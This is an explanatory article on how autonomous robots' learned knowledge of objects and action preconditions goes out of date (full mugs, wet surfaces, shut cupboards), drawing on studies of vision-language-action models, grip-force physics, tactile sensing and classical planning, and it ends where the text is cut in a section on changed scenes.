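# Safety risks from outdated learned knowledge in autonomous robots

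## What robots learn about objects and how that knowledge goes out of date

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements. For decades, engineers wrote most of the rules for handling objects by hand. Current robots learn many of those rules from recordings of people doing chores, pictures and text from the internet, and their own past attempts. A robot's prior knowledge is everything it brings to a situation from training or past operation, whether stored in a neural network, a written rule, a map or a record. This knowledge lets a robot lift a mug without weighing it first, but the robot will lift it as if it weighed the same as the mugs in the recordings.

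A household robot arm has put away the same ceramic mug a few hundred times, always empty. One morning the mug is full of hot coffee, so some of its physical properties have changed. Physical properties are the features that determine how an object responds to contact (mass, friction, stiffness, fragility, contents and temperature). On another day the mug is empty but the cupboard is shut, so the action lacks a precondition, a fact that must be true before an action starts for it to work or be safe. On a third day someone has replaced the mug with a thin plastic copy that looks the same on camera but buckles under the robot's usual grip. In each case, the robot is running the same software that worked the day before.

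### Where the knowledge sits

A robot's policy is the part that turns its observations into its next movement. In many current robots, the policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and directly outputs movements. The company Physical Intelligence makes a well-known line of VLAs, including the model presented in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). Developers usually start with a vision-language model (VLM), which has learned from large amounts of images and text what things look like and what people call them. They add a component that outputs actions and train the result on recordings of objects being manipulated. Xiaomi (2026) used more than 100,000 hours of these recordings for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, then added further data that included over 7,200 hours of robots working in real homes.

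Such a model's knowledge of mugs is spread over billions of numerical weights, so developers can't correct the mass of a mug by editing a single line. Instead, they fine-tune the model by collecting demonstrations of the behaviour they want and training the network further to reproduce them. In *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, Chand and Villa Floran (2026) measured how success varied with the number of demonstrations, using six VLAs and several sets of ten manipulation tasks in simulation. On the easiest set, five of the six models reached 97 to 99% success after training on all 432 demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations, about five per task, success ranged from 31 to 94%. The results also depended on which weights were trained. When they froze the vision-language part and trained only the action part, the success rate of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on long tasks fell from 98%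 to 47%, whereas that of the recent versions of Nvidia's GR00T hardly changed.

These figures are for teaching a task. Correcting one outdated fact about one object might take less data, but it might also disrupt behaviour that was fine before. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists such forgetting as a standard problem when policies learn in sequence. Somebody also has to notice the error, gather new data and run the training. Even a fast method takes much longer than a spill. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence described one that improves a VLA on precise tasks with a few hours of data.

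In another design, a general-purpose VLM planner reads images and text and picks the robot's next step, and a separate controller carries it out. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a humanoid robot with a library of skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers, plus a memory of where things were. Without extra training, the robot tidied a kitchen it had never been in, including throwing out cartons that had gone bad. Such a planner has a chatbot's broad, second-hand knowledge of objects. A person can adjust that knowledge with a sentence ("the mug is full"), which takes effect at the next decision and lasts as long as it stays in the model's input, but the weights don't change until the developer releases a new model.

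The skills that a planner calls on also hold knowledge. Engineers write some of them by hand, often as a behaviour tree, a branching structure of actions and the checks that decide which one runs. An engineer can read a check and rewrite it in an afternoon, but *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) explains that a classical tree adapts mostly in ways its designers wrote into it beforehand. Other skills are small learned policies, which, like a VLA, have to be retrained to change them.

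A correction to one part of a robot's system may not reach the others. If the planner has the sentence about the full mug in its input, but can only send the request "pick up the mug" to the part that carries out the plan, the robot's grip and speed stay the same. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the part that executes a plan cannot recover a requirement that the part above it left out.

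Some robots also use a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of the robot's actions, such as where an object will be a second later. The robot can then compare the predicted results of several movements before making any of them. Luo and colleagues describe a gripper whose contact model wrongly classifies a light touch as a stable hold. Engineers can improve the model's predictions by refitting it to fresh contact data. Until they do, a planner that relies on the model will choose the bad grasp because the model predicts that it will hold.

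Episodic memory is the fastest store to change. It is a collection of past situations, actions and outcomes that the robot searches for guidance. The robot can add a record after every attempt, and Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that it can do so without changing the model's weights. But new records don't correct old ones. The few hundred entries in which the mug was light remain, and they closely resemble the present scene. The result is a memory trap, in which a stored episode matches the situation but its action is no longer valid. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, therefore call for memories that a robot can recheck, give less weight to or forget when its sensors or operating conditions change.

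### What an object is, and how it behaves

Each of these stores can be right about what an object is and wrong about how it will behave. The clearest formal statement of the difference comes from a position paper of June 2026. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, split what a VLA does into semantic mapping (working out which object this is, how it stands to other things and what the instruction asks for) and physical action decision (choosing a movement under the constraints of dynamics and contact). In slightly simplified notation, they write the policy as

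$$a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid s, p)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, and the policy $\pi$ draws it from a probability distribution that depends on two things. The semantic content $s$ is what the vision-language part extracts from the current image and the instruction. The physical context $p$ covers mass, friction, the geometry of contact and the like. Current VLAs, on their account, rest on an unstated assumption:

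$$\pi(a_t \mid s, p) \approx \pi(a_t \mid s)$$

In the kitchen, this approximation assumes that once the robot knows the mug is on the table and goes in the cupboard, it can ignore the mug's weight and heat and still move it correctly. That works for an empty mug but fails for a full one, which needs a slow, level carry even though the mug and the instruction are the same. Chen and colleagues use this comparison to test whether a capability is physical. They hold the meaning of the scene fixed, vary the physical conditions, and see whether success requires a different action.

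Chen and colleagues argue that images and text cannot supply $p$. A VLM learns its categories, spatial relations and goals from still pictures paired with words, which do not record how a particular object responds to a particular force. Two objects can look identical but differ in mass or friction, so no computation on the image alone can return the right value for both. Adding more pictures does not help, because none of them contains the missing quantity. They conclude that the semantic representation cannot encode the physical context, whatever the size of the model or the dataset.

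Pictures and text may not reveal how look-alike objects differ, but text contains many physical facts, and a vision-language model (VLM) can give a sensible estimate of a ceramic mug's weight. If the camera looks down into the mug, it will also see the coffee. When the evidence about a particular mug is out of view, the model falls back on a typical value. That value is correct on most days, so ordinary use gives little warning of when it will be wrong.

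Unlike a VLM, a VLA also learns from robot recordings, in which contact has consequences. Chen and colleagues count such data as a possible source of physical understanding, but they argue that success rates cannot show whether a policy uses that understanding or merely matches the scene to similar scenes from training. They cite Google's RT-2, a VLA from 2023, which found and approached the right objects but lost control of a rolling pen and of a banana whose centre of mass shifted. Its developers blamed a shortage of robot data. They may well be right, but the experiments could not rule out that RT-2 ignored the physical context when choosing its actions. To test whether today's VLAs ignore mass, experimenters have to vary it.

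A robot can learn about the physical context by touching things. Gao and colleagues mention that a small push can reveal how an object responds to force. This helps only if the push comes before the risky part of the action and the policy uses the result. A robot that grasps the mug's handle without pushing first gets no evidence of the coffee's weight until the mug is in the air.

### A rule that has lost its condition

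Outdated knowledge is knowledge that was correct where and when the robot learned it but is wrong for the object or scene now in front of the robot. It is easiest to handle as a rule that action $a$ is safe if condition $C$ holds. For the mug, $a$ is a quick lift with a firm grip and a careless tilt, and $C$ is roughly "the mug is empty, the cupboard is open, and the mug's wall is stiff enough to take the grip".

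The full rule, that the quick lift $a$ is safe if the mug is empty ($C$), never goes out of date. It is still true on the coffee morning. But $C$ held every time during learning, so the data contain no example of what happens without it, and the robot learns the shorter rule "$a$ is safe for this mug". The two rules give the same behaviour as long as $C$ holds. Once $C$ stops holding, they differ, but the robot still has only the shorter rule.

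How easily anyone can put the condition back depends on where the rule is stored. A behaviour tree has an obvious place for it, as a check before the action. A stored episode can include it too, and Huang and colleagues treat a retained fact as including the physical conditions that determine whether it still applies to the current robot and scene. The weights of a VLA have no separate place for the condition. The model can only learn to behave differently with full and empty mugs, which requires training data with both. $C$ also covers more than the object. Luo and colleagues mention a repaired grasp that stops working once someone replaces the gripper, even though the object hasn't changed.

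Some of what a robot learns was never true. If a simulator gave glazed ceramic the friction of rubber, a policy trained in it would be wrong about mugs from its first day. Rostamnia and colleagues, who classify the reasons robots need to adapt, distinguish four ways in which knowledge can differ from reality. Abstraction means that designers deliberately left out a detail to keep a model manageable. Incompleteness means that information is missing, as when a rover meets a kind of terrain absent from its model. Inaccuracy means that the information is incorrect, as when a robot grasps an object using a bad estimate of its mass or friction. Drift, which matches outdated knowledge most closely, means that something once valid no longer fits the world, as when a map shows a clear corridor after someone has put an obstacle in it. Other authors classify these problems differently.

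A mass estimate that has become outdated has the same effect on a mug as one that was always inaccurate, but testing is less likely to catch it. A careful test before release has a fair chance of exposing an error that was present from the start, such as a model that treats ceramic as rubbery. The rule about the empty mug would have passed the same test because it was correct at the time.

The plastic copy is a less clear example of "drift" because the object itself did not change. The robot learned its rule on a different object and encountered the copy later. The rule still counts as outdated knowledge because it was correct for the object the robot learned it on, but it depended on an unstated condition, a stiff wall, that the copy does not meet.

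### Failed tasks and safety failures

Most experiments on robot learning score a run by whether the robot reached the goal, which is a poor measure of danger. A robot that misses the mug fails the task without hurting anyone, while one that spills hot coffee on somebody's hand still succeeds if it puts the mug on its shelf. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) counts harm to people, animals, property and the robot itself as physical harm, whether it happens during the action, an interruption or recovery. Interruptions matter because a robot that detects something odd and stops halfway is still holding hot coffee over the floor.

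Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, use the term "unsafe success" for a run that meets its goal and violates a safety condition on the way. In one of their simulated tasks the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle leans on the can. A policy that simply grabs the can lets the bottle fall, and a conventional goal check still awards full marks. Their scoring splits the usual success rate into two parts:

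$$\text{success rate} = \text{safe success rate} + \text{unsafe success rate}$$

They report the overall rate of violations separately, with the warning that a policy can keep that rate low by hardly acting at all.

Unsafe runs are common, even among those that complete the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to two standard simulated benchmarks without otherwise changing them. The checks included limits of 200 newtons on contact force and 15 degrees on the tilt of certain objects while they were being moved. Fifteen policies with average success above 90% on tabletop tasks broke at least one limit in 18 to 28% of runs. In the kitchen benchmark, each policy broke at least one limit in 38 to 56% of its *successful* runs. The success and safety scores also ranked some policies differently. GR00T N1.7 scored almost 25 points better than the older OpenVLA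 on success but about five points worse on safety.

These percentages are not injury rates, because the limits are only proxies for harm and some are strict. For example, moving a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres counts as a violation. The scenes also contain no people, and Fan and colleagues say that detecting heat damage and actual spills would need further signals, so the results omit most of the dangers of a full mug of coffee. *OopsieVerse* (2026) covers more of these dangers by simulating damage from heat and liquids, and it also finds that a capable VLA often completes household tasks while breaking things.

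Most tests with changed objects still measure the task completion rate. *RoboAda* (2026), for example, makes every movable object in a simulated benchmark heavier without changing its appearance, and reports the percentage of tasks that policies with fixed parameters still complete. A drop in that percentage is good evidence that the policy's knowledge no longer fits the object. However, it does not distinguish runs in which the arm failed to lift the load from runs in which it dropped the load on something, and the robot may have handled objects roughly even in the runs it completed.

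## Objects whose physical properties have changed

Everyday activities can make a robot's knowledge of an object out of date. People fill mugs, wash plates, heat soup and buy their usual shampoo in a new bottle. These changes range from obvious to barely visible in a camera image.

### Ordinary causes of change

Filling and emptying probably cause the largest everyday changes in mass. A sealed, opaque milk carton looks the same full or empty, and a camera at table height can't see the coffee in an open mug. Liquid also moves, so the centre of mass of a half-full bottle shifts when the robot tilts it.

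Water makes most glazed and plastic surfaces slippery, and a thin film of it is hard to see. It also softens paper and cardboard, though these often darken or sag. Heat is even harder to see. A hot ceramic mug is as heavy and stiff as a cold one, so the robot's usual grip still works, but the mug can burn the person who takes it. A thin plastic cup poses the same risk when hot, and it also softens.

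Wear and damage can be just as hard to see. A hairline crack barely changes how a glass looks. Beveridge and Nayar (2026), in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, needed special lighting to reveal bruising inside an apple after a robot had gripped it. They also point out that damage from careless handling adds up, so a robot can cause some of the changes that make its own knowledge outdated.

Friction depends on both surfaces in contact, so a dusty or worn gripper pad can have the same effect as a wet mug. A product redesign can have the same effect as the plastic copy of the mug, for example when a manufacturer replaces a glass bottle with a thin plastic one but keeps the shape and label.

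### How hard a gripper has to squeeze

A two-finger gripper holds a mug by pressing on it from both sides. If each finger presses with force $N$, friction at that finger can support a load of up to $\mu N$. The friction coefficient $\mu$ describes how well the two surfaces grip each other. Together, the fingers have to carry the mug's weight and accelerate it upwards:

$$2\mu N \ge m(g + a)$$

Here $m$ is the mass, $g$ is gravity (9.81 m/s²) and $a$ is the upward acceleration of the lift. The smallest force that holds the mug is therefore

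$$N_{\min} = \frac{m(g + a)}{2\mu}$$

Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, simulated a mug that weighs 16.5 g by default and 186.1 g with coffee in it. With $\mu = 0.5$ and a brisk lift of $a = 2$ m/s², those masses give the following forces, on the assumption that wetness halves the friction:

| Mug | Mass | $\mu$ | Minimum force per finger |
|---|---|---|---|
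| Empty, dry | 16.5 g | 0.5 | 0.2 N |
| Empty, wet | 16.5 g | 0.25 | 0.4 N |
| Full, dry | 186.1 g | 0.5 | 2.2 N |
| Full, wet | 186.1 g | 0.25 | 4.4 N |

Robots rarely grip with only the minimum force needed. A robot that habitually applies 3 N per finger could hold the full mug when it is dry, because that force supports up to 254 g. When the mug is wet, the same force supports only 127 g, so the full mug slips. Tests with dry mugs, full or empty, would not reveal this problem. Lifting more slowly has a limited effect, because most of the load is the mug's weight. Even with almost no acceleration, the full dry mug needs 1.8 N.

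A $\mu$ of 0.5 is near the slippery end of the range for dry objects. *TacDexGrasp* (2026) measured friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.2 for twelve objects by gradually opening a gripper until each one slipped. The simulated increase in mass is also larger than for many real mugs. A ceramic mug might weigh 350 g empty and 600 g full, which raises the minimum grip force from about 4 N to 7 N. An elevenfold increase is realistic for thin cartons and plastic bottles, which weigh little compared with their contents.

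For soft objects, the formula overestimates the force. A ripe tomato flattens against the fingers, and the larger contact area helps to hold it. Beveridge and Nayar write the balance for an object at rest as

$$\mu F + \tau A = mg$$

where $F$ is the grasp force, $A$ is the contact area and $\tau$ is the shear strength of the contact. In their model, light and pliable objects benefit most from the extra term.

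There is also an upper limit. If $N_{\max}$ is the force at which the object bruises, dents or cracks, a safe grip has to satisfy

$$N_{\min} \le N \le N_{\max}$$

*Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects* (2026) treats such limits as inherent in every grasp of an unfamiliar object and unknown to the robot beforehand. Suppose a disposable cup has the same masses as the simulated mug and buckles at 3 N. Any force between 2.2 and 3 N is safe when the cup is full and dry. If the full cup is wet, any pinch grip strong enough to hold it would crush it, so the robot has to support it from below. A wine glass with a hairline crack needs the same grip force as an intact one but breaks at a lower force, so a grip that was safe before the glass cracked can shatter it.

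Beveridge and Nayar compared ways of setting the force in 5,000 simulated grasps of fruit and vegetables. A constant 3 N per finger, enough for the largest item, held almost every item but exceeded the necessary force by about 2.1 N on average. Setting the force from the average properties of each kind of produce cut the excess to 0.2 N but lowered the success rate to 89%. Both methods left signs of internal damage in a real apple. The second method relies only on prior knowledge and treats every peach as the average peach, so it squeezes some too hard and drops others.

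Judging grasps only by success rate favours a policy that always grips hard. *GIFT* (2026) compared two policies for a robot hand, one with estimates of fingertip force and one without. Both grasped the object in all 25 trials, but the median grip force was 1.20 N with the estimates and 2.55 N without them. Gripping hard is a simple way to handle objects that turn out heavier or more slippery than expected, but it increases the risk of damage when an object has become more fragile.

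### What VLAs encode about weight and fragility

A robot that knew an object's weight and fragility could set its grip accordingly. Xu tested whether vision-language-action models (VLAs) encode such properties, and then whether the encoded properties influence the robot's movements. The study covered seven models: Physical Intelligence's π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, OpenVLA, SmolVLA and VLA-JEPA.

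Xu selected 200 objects from one large collection of robot recordings and 88 from another, then used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to give each object twelve labels based only on its name. Five labels described physical properties (mass, fragility, deformability, friction and size). The others were material, sound, price, category, usual location, colour and disposability. For graded properties such as mass, GPT-4.1 compared two objects at a time, and Xu turned the comparisons into a ranking. The mass comparisons were about 84% accurate when checked against measured weights, but Xu had no human reference data for friction.

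Each VLA then received a camera image of an object and an instruction to pick it up, while Xu recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Xu used 80% of the objects to fit a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a coefficient and adds up the results, and tested whether it could tell which of two remaining objects was heavier. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A much higher score shows that the activations contain information about the objects' weight in an easily readable form, although the network may not use it.

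On average, the probes could read all twelve properties to some degree. The activations for the object's name were usually the most informative, and probes on them beat chance by 19 percentage points for both mass and fragility, an accuracy of about 69%. The margins were 41 points for category and 37 for material, but these are not quite comparable because category and material are multiple-choice questions, whose lower chance level leaves more room for improvement. Sound and price are better comparisons because the probes ranked pairs of objects for them too. The margins were 31 points for sound and 30 for price, so the probes read price more accurately than mass.

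Xu's other method, representational similarity analysis, measures whether objects that are similar in a property, such as mass, produce similar activations overall. It correlates the differences between every pair of objects' activations with the differences in that property. A score of 1 means that both rank the pairs in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated. In the activations for object names, usual location scored 0.29 and material 0.28, while no physical property scored above 0.21. Fragility scored zero or below in the activations for camera images and actions, even though the probes could detect it there. A probe can detect a faint signal among much stronger ones that mostly determine the similarity score.

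Training on robot recordings had mixed effects on how much information the activations held about physical properties. The name activations were less informative about eleven of the twelve properties in the VLAs than in the VLMs from which developers built them, and the probes' accuracy fell by 10 points for fragility and 8 for mass. In the activations for the main camera, accuracy rose by 8 points for mass and 3 for fragility. The properties that dominated the similarity scores stayed largely the same. Xu suggests that the demonstrations are partly responsible, since they mainly capture whether a task succeeds and may favour the same movement for many different objects. Training a network to copy the same lift for a sponge and a jar does little to teach it to distinguish their weights.

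These results concern typical objects, because GPT-4.1 never saw the particular ones in the recordings. A perfect probe would show that a VLA distinguishes mugs from sponges by weight, but that distinction does not help when a particular mug is heavier than usual because it is full.

### Heavier objects in simulation

Xu also changed the weight of individual objects in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. LIBERO gives every object a density of 100 kg/m³, a tenth the density of water, so a carton of milk weighs only 31.7 g. Xu added the mass of realistic contents without changing the containers' shapes or starting positions. The full containers weighed 48 to 648 g, 8 to 25 times their default mass. Six of the seven VLAs, all but GR00T, attempted each of 23 tasks 20 times in each condition.

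Thirteen tasks used closed containers, so the robot could learn of the change only from the instruction. The robot had to pick up "the full carton of milk", which now weighed 308.9 g. In two control conditions, the carton kept its original mass and the instruction called it either "the carton of milk" or "the empty carton of milk". The other ten tasks used open mugs and a bowl. For these, Xu kept the original instruction and made coffee or soup visible inside.

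With the closed containers, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71% to 12% and OpenVLA's from 81% to 49%. The added weight caused little of this drop. In the controls, renaming the object without making it heavier lowered success nearly as much, and the extra mass lowered it by at most a further 8 points in any model compared with the "empty" wording. π0.5 and VLA-JEPA stayed within 5 points of their original success rates under every wording.

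With the open containers, π0-FAST's success rate fell from 93% to 74% and π0.5's from 90% to 77%. The other models' success rates also fell. Xu did not test a condition in which the coffee was visible but added no weight, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar image rather than the load.

To see whether the policies adjusted their movements, Xu compared the ten commands that followed the closing of the gripper. The measure is a ratio:

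$$R = \frac{\text{average difference between original and changed runs}}{\text{average difference between runs in the same condition}}$$

A value near 1 means that the change altered the commands no more than they ordinarily vary between runs. Most values were close to 1, so most policies lifted the heavy object the same way as the light one.

Three models were exceptions. SmolVLA lifted more slowly when the instruction said "full", with a ratio of 1.38 for vertical movement. It also slowed down for the "empty" and neutral wordings, so it was responding to the new words and not to weight. π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA changed their lifts when coffee or soup was visible, with ratios of 1.33 and 1.15, but they lifted the heavier container faster in all ten tasks. People lift heavier containers more slowly, according to the studies of human movement that Xu cites.

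A simulator lets an experimenter change only an object's mass, which is hard to do with real objects, so Xu's results are good evidence that these policies do not adjust their lift to an object's weight. They are much weaker evidence about how often a real robot would drop something, because LIBERO's objects are so light that the simulated robot has a lot of force to spare. In a pilot for *RoboAda*, making objects 20 times heavier and cutting friction to a tenth left the policy's success rate unchanged. By the grip formula, an object 20 times heavier needs 20 times the force, so the simulated gripper must have been squeezing far harder than the original objects required. The success rate of Cosmos Policy, which also predicts future camera images, dropped from 98.8% to 58.0% only when the objects were 100 times heavier, with a typical object weighing 2.3 kg. The small effect of mass in Xu's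 closed containers is consistent with this spare force.

LIBERO also doesn't show the damage a hard squeeze could do, because its rigid objects cannot dent or crack. Its policies can open or close the gripper but have no separate command for grip force, so Xu could look for adjustments only in the motion. Keeping the same lift is not necessarily a mistake if the gripper has plenty of force in reserve. It would be a mistake with real coffee, which can spill, unlike Xu's simulated coffee, which was an image with added mass.

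The simulated effect of a load on the arm itself seems more realistic. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) compared a simulated heavy payload with a real arm carrying a load. The real arm deviated more from its commands after it grasped the load, and the simulation reproduced this increase better than random noise did.

In other tasks, a single motion is less likely to work for every mass. *PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu et al., 2026) tested VLAs on throwing objects to a target, which depends on mass, centre of mass and friction. All the current VLAs tested succeeded in fewer than 3% of attempts overall. Giving the policies the true physical properties helped substantially when they threw uniform objects to one fixed target, so missing knowledge of the object accounts for part of the failure in at least that simple case.

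### What touch can correct

The natural response to Xu's results is to have the robot feel the load, so that it does not need to know the mass in advance, since a position paper by Chen, Manchester and Chen had already argued that images cannot supply an object's physical properties. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *ViTacPhys*, which estimates these properties during the grasp and passes them to the policy.

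One person wore pressure sensors on three fingertips and a camera on the wrist, and grasped 60 everyday objects 30 times each. The researchers weighed every object, measured its stiffness by pinching it, and measured its friction by tilting a silicone-coated board until the object slid. A network learned to predict stiffness as a number, and to classify mass and friction as low, medium or high, from one-second clips of video and pressure readings. It also received a written description of each object's likely properties, which GPT-5.4 generated from five images taken before contact.

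For new objects of familiar kinds, the network chose the right mass class 87.5% of the time and the right friction class 97.5% of the time. Its stiffness estimates were off by 9% on average. Without contact, using only the written description, its accuracy for mass fell to 54%. When the training objects were less varied, with one from each of seven categories, it classified mass correctly only 49% of the time.

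Liu and colleagues then adapted the network to a robot hand and tested it on 40 familiar objects and on six pairs of new objects that looked similar but had different properties. Each object had three trials. They compared their policy with ACT, a standard method for imitating demonstrations, which received no property estimates. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot lifted and held the object:

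| Policy | Familiar objects | Look-alike pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 86.7% | 63.9% |
| Policy with predicted properties | 95.0% | 83.4% |
| Policy with true properties | 96.6% | 91.7% |

The successes in these figures include grasps that visibly crushed a soft object. Excluding those grasps increases the advantage of the predicted properties over ACT on the look-alikes from 19.5 to 38.9 percentage points, because part of ACT's apparent success came from squeezing too hard.

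The look-alike test comes close to the problem of a changed object, because contact reveals properties that differ from those the object's appearance suggests. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, with 36 trials per policy. It also leaves out several dangers. Lifting and holding a rigid object counted as success, so a new crack in a glass would not have affected the score. The policy controlled only the hand, and a separate controller moved the arm. If the system correctly classified the coffee mug as heavy, it could grip the mug more firmly but could not carry it more slowly.

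Touch also seems to correct a robot's estimate of mass better than its estimate of friction, so a full mug is an easier case than a wet one. When Liu and colleagues removed the camera images, accuracy for friction fell from 97.5% to 84.4%, a larger drop than when they removed the pressure images, so the system was relying partly on appearance to estimate friction. Each object also had a single friction label, so the network could not learn from the training data that the same mug may be dry one day and wet the next. Beveridge and Nayar found a similar imbalance with a different touch sensor. In simulation, their estimates had a correlation of 0.88 with true mass but only 0.28 with true friction.

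Beveridge and Nayar also ran the most direct test of whether touch can override wrong knowledge. They gave their estimator properties that did not match the object in the gripper. The average error in grip force rose from 0.51 to 0.62 N, and the success rate fell only from 95% to 93%. For these objects, all simulated fruit and vegetables, the readings from the fingers made up for most of the incorrect starting information.

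Adding a touch sensor to a policy does not guarantee this kind of correction. ViTacFormer, another policy that uses touch, failed on most objects in the tests by Liu and colleagues. *TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to move a can that was either empty or full of marbles, using each of six touch sensors in turn. Averaged over the sensors, success with the full can rose modestly, from 65% without touch to 77% with it. A contact microphone costing $27 raised successes from six in ten trials to all ten. With the most expensive sensor, which cost $965, successes fell from nine to eight, though differences of one or two trials mean little.

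Practice with different weights may matter as much as the sensor. *VTLA-RL* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) tested a robot on a drinks can and a milk carton that looked the same at every weight. Its touch-sensing policy first learned from demonstrations at fixed weights, then practised in simulation with varying ones. On a real robot, it succeeded in 100% of trials at the lightest weights, 95% at the middle ones and 70% at the heaviest (700 g for the can and 650 g for the carton). A similar policy that had practised without touch succeeded in 90%, 50% and 25%. A policy with touch but without this practice succeeded in 65%, 65% and 35%, which was worse at the lightest weights than practice without touch. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The researchers covered the fingertip sensors with a film because the bare sensors gripped so well that the containers rarely slipped.

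Even a robot with a well-trained sense of touch can feel the weight only once it starts lifting, so it has to choose its initial force from prior knowledge. It can still treat an unexpected load as a warning, but it must react before the mug slips. Some methods take longer than a single lift to adapt. The method in *Tracing Energy Flow* (2025) learned within a minute of handling unfamiliar objects to hold them for longer. However, it works only for rigid objects whose mass stays fixed, which excludes a cup that someone fills while the robot is holding it.

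## Actions whose preconditions are not met

A robot putting away a mug can judge the mug's weight correctly, choose a good grip, and still fail because somebody has shut the cupboard. The robot can only check for this if its software or training records that the cupboard must be open.

### How robots represent what an action needs

Classical planning software records such dependencies explicitly. The University of Texas at Austin's *Planning* describes STRIPS, an early planning language for robots from the Stanford Research Institute. In STRIPS, the robot's model of the world is a set of facts, and each action comes with three lists. For putting the mug away, they might look like this:

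| List | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Facts that must be true beforehand | The robot is at the cupboard, the robot is holding the mug, the cupboard is open |
| Delete list | Facts that the action makes false | The robot is holding the mug |
| Add list | Facts that the action makes true | The mug is in the cupboard, the gripper is empty |

If $s$ is the current set of facts, the robot can apply action $a$ when $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, meaning that every precondition is among the facts. The planner then predicts the new set of facts:

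$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

When the cupboard is shut, the planner searches for an action that makes "the cupboard is open" true and puts it earlier in the plan. An engineer doesn't have to foresee this particular combination of mug and cupboard, but must have listed the open cupboard as a precondition, and the planner's record of the cupboard must be current. If the cupboard is shut but still recorded as open from yesterday, the planner produces a logically valid plan that omits the step of opening it, and the robot hits the door with the mug.

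Learned skills need a different description, because they work on camera images and joint angles instead of facts. Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, define a skill as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$ contains the states from which the skill may start, $\pi$ is its policy, and $\beta$ determines when to stop. A detector $d$ translates each raw state $\tilde{s}$ into the planner's facts. To let a planner call the skill, they assume that

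$$I \supseteq \{\tilde{s} : d(\tilde{s}) \supseteq \text{pre}(a)\}$$

The assumption is that the skill can start from any state in which the detector reports that the listed preconditions hold. It is wrong if the list omits something the skill needs. Even with a complete list, the robot will start the skill at the wrong time if the detector classifies a barely ajar cupboard as open.

A VLA usually has no explicit initiation set. It outputs movements for any image, including one of a shut cupboard. The states from which it works reliably are roughly those that resemble the start of its training demonstrations, but nothing in the network specifies which states those are.

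### Why nobody can finish the list

Writing longer lists of preconditions never quite solves the problem, as the computer scientist John McCarthy explained in *Circumscription* (1980). Crossing a river in a rowboat, for example, requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. An engineer can keep adding such conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone else will still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

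*Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of the same paper, uses a well-known puzzle about getting six people across a river in a two-person boat to illustrate the problem. A solver objects to the standard answer because the boat might leak or have no oars. Once the puzzle rules those out, the solver suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat. The preconditions for the mug and the cupboard can be extended in the same way. The shelf must have a free space, no cat sleeping on it, dry paint, and enough strength to bear the weight.

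McCarthy's proposal was to replace the endless list with a single condition, that nothing prevents the action. For moving a block $x$ onto a block $y$ in situation $s$, the rule is

$$\forall x, y, s:\ \big(\forall z\ \neg\text{prevents}(z, \text{move}(x,y), s)\big) \rightarrow \text{on}(x, y, \text{result}(\text{move}(x,y), s))$$

Under the rule, if no $z$ prevents the move, $x$ will be on $y$ afterwards. Separate rules list known obstacles, such as another block on top or a block that is too heavy. Circumscription adds the assumption that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. If the program later learns of another obstacle, it withdraws the conclusion.

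McCarthy made clear that this step is a guess. The solver can take it for granted in a puzzle, but "in life it is a rule of conjecture". A program could act on the resulting plan at once or first look for facts that might change it.

McCarthy allows a program to assume that a block is not too heavy, because the facts would have shown it if it were. This assumption is reasonable for an obstacle the robot would have noticed, such as a second block on top, but risky for conditions it would not have noticed, such as the weight of a sealed milk carton or the heat of a burner seen through an ordinary camera.

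McCarthy also rejected the suggestion that probabilities would solve the problem, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they think of sea monsters, and so have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. Large language models have made this less of an obstacle than it was in 1980. Their training text covers leaking boats and hot stoves, so they can bring up a condition that no engineer wrote down. Experimenters can measure whether they do so at the right moment.

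### Conditions for success and conditions for safety

Some preconditions determine whether an action works, and others determine whether it is safe. A drawer has to be open before a robot can put a spoon in it. A burner should be cold before a robot wipes it with a cloth. A robot that is holding the cloth and can reach the burner can clean a hot one just as well, but the cloth may catch fire.

Robots are much less likely to notice an unmet safety condition than one that makes the action fail. If the drawer is shut, the spoon does not end up inside it, so a robot that compares the predicted result with the actual one detects an error. A hot burner does not prevent any of the predicted results, so unless the robot also checks for heat or damage, it records a success, which makes the same action look more reliable next time.

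The two kinds of condition overlap. A shut cupboard stops the robot from putting the mug away, and becomes a safety problem if the robot keeps pushing.

### Changed scenes and ambiguous images

A robot that fails at a closed container may have misread the image or been unable to change its behaviour. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark published in September, partly separates these explanations. It modifies LIBERO's simulated household tasks in two ways, both concerning whether a container is open and how an object is positioned.

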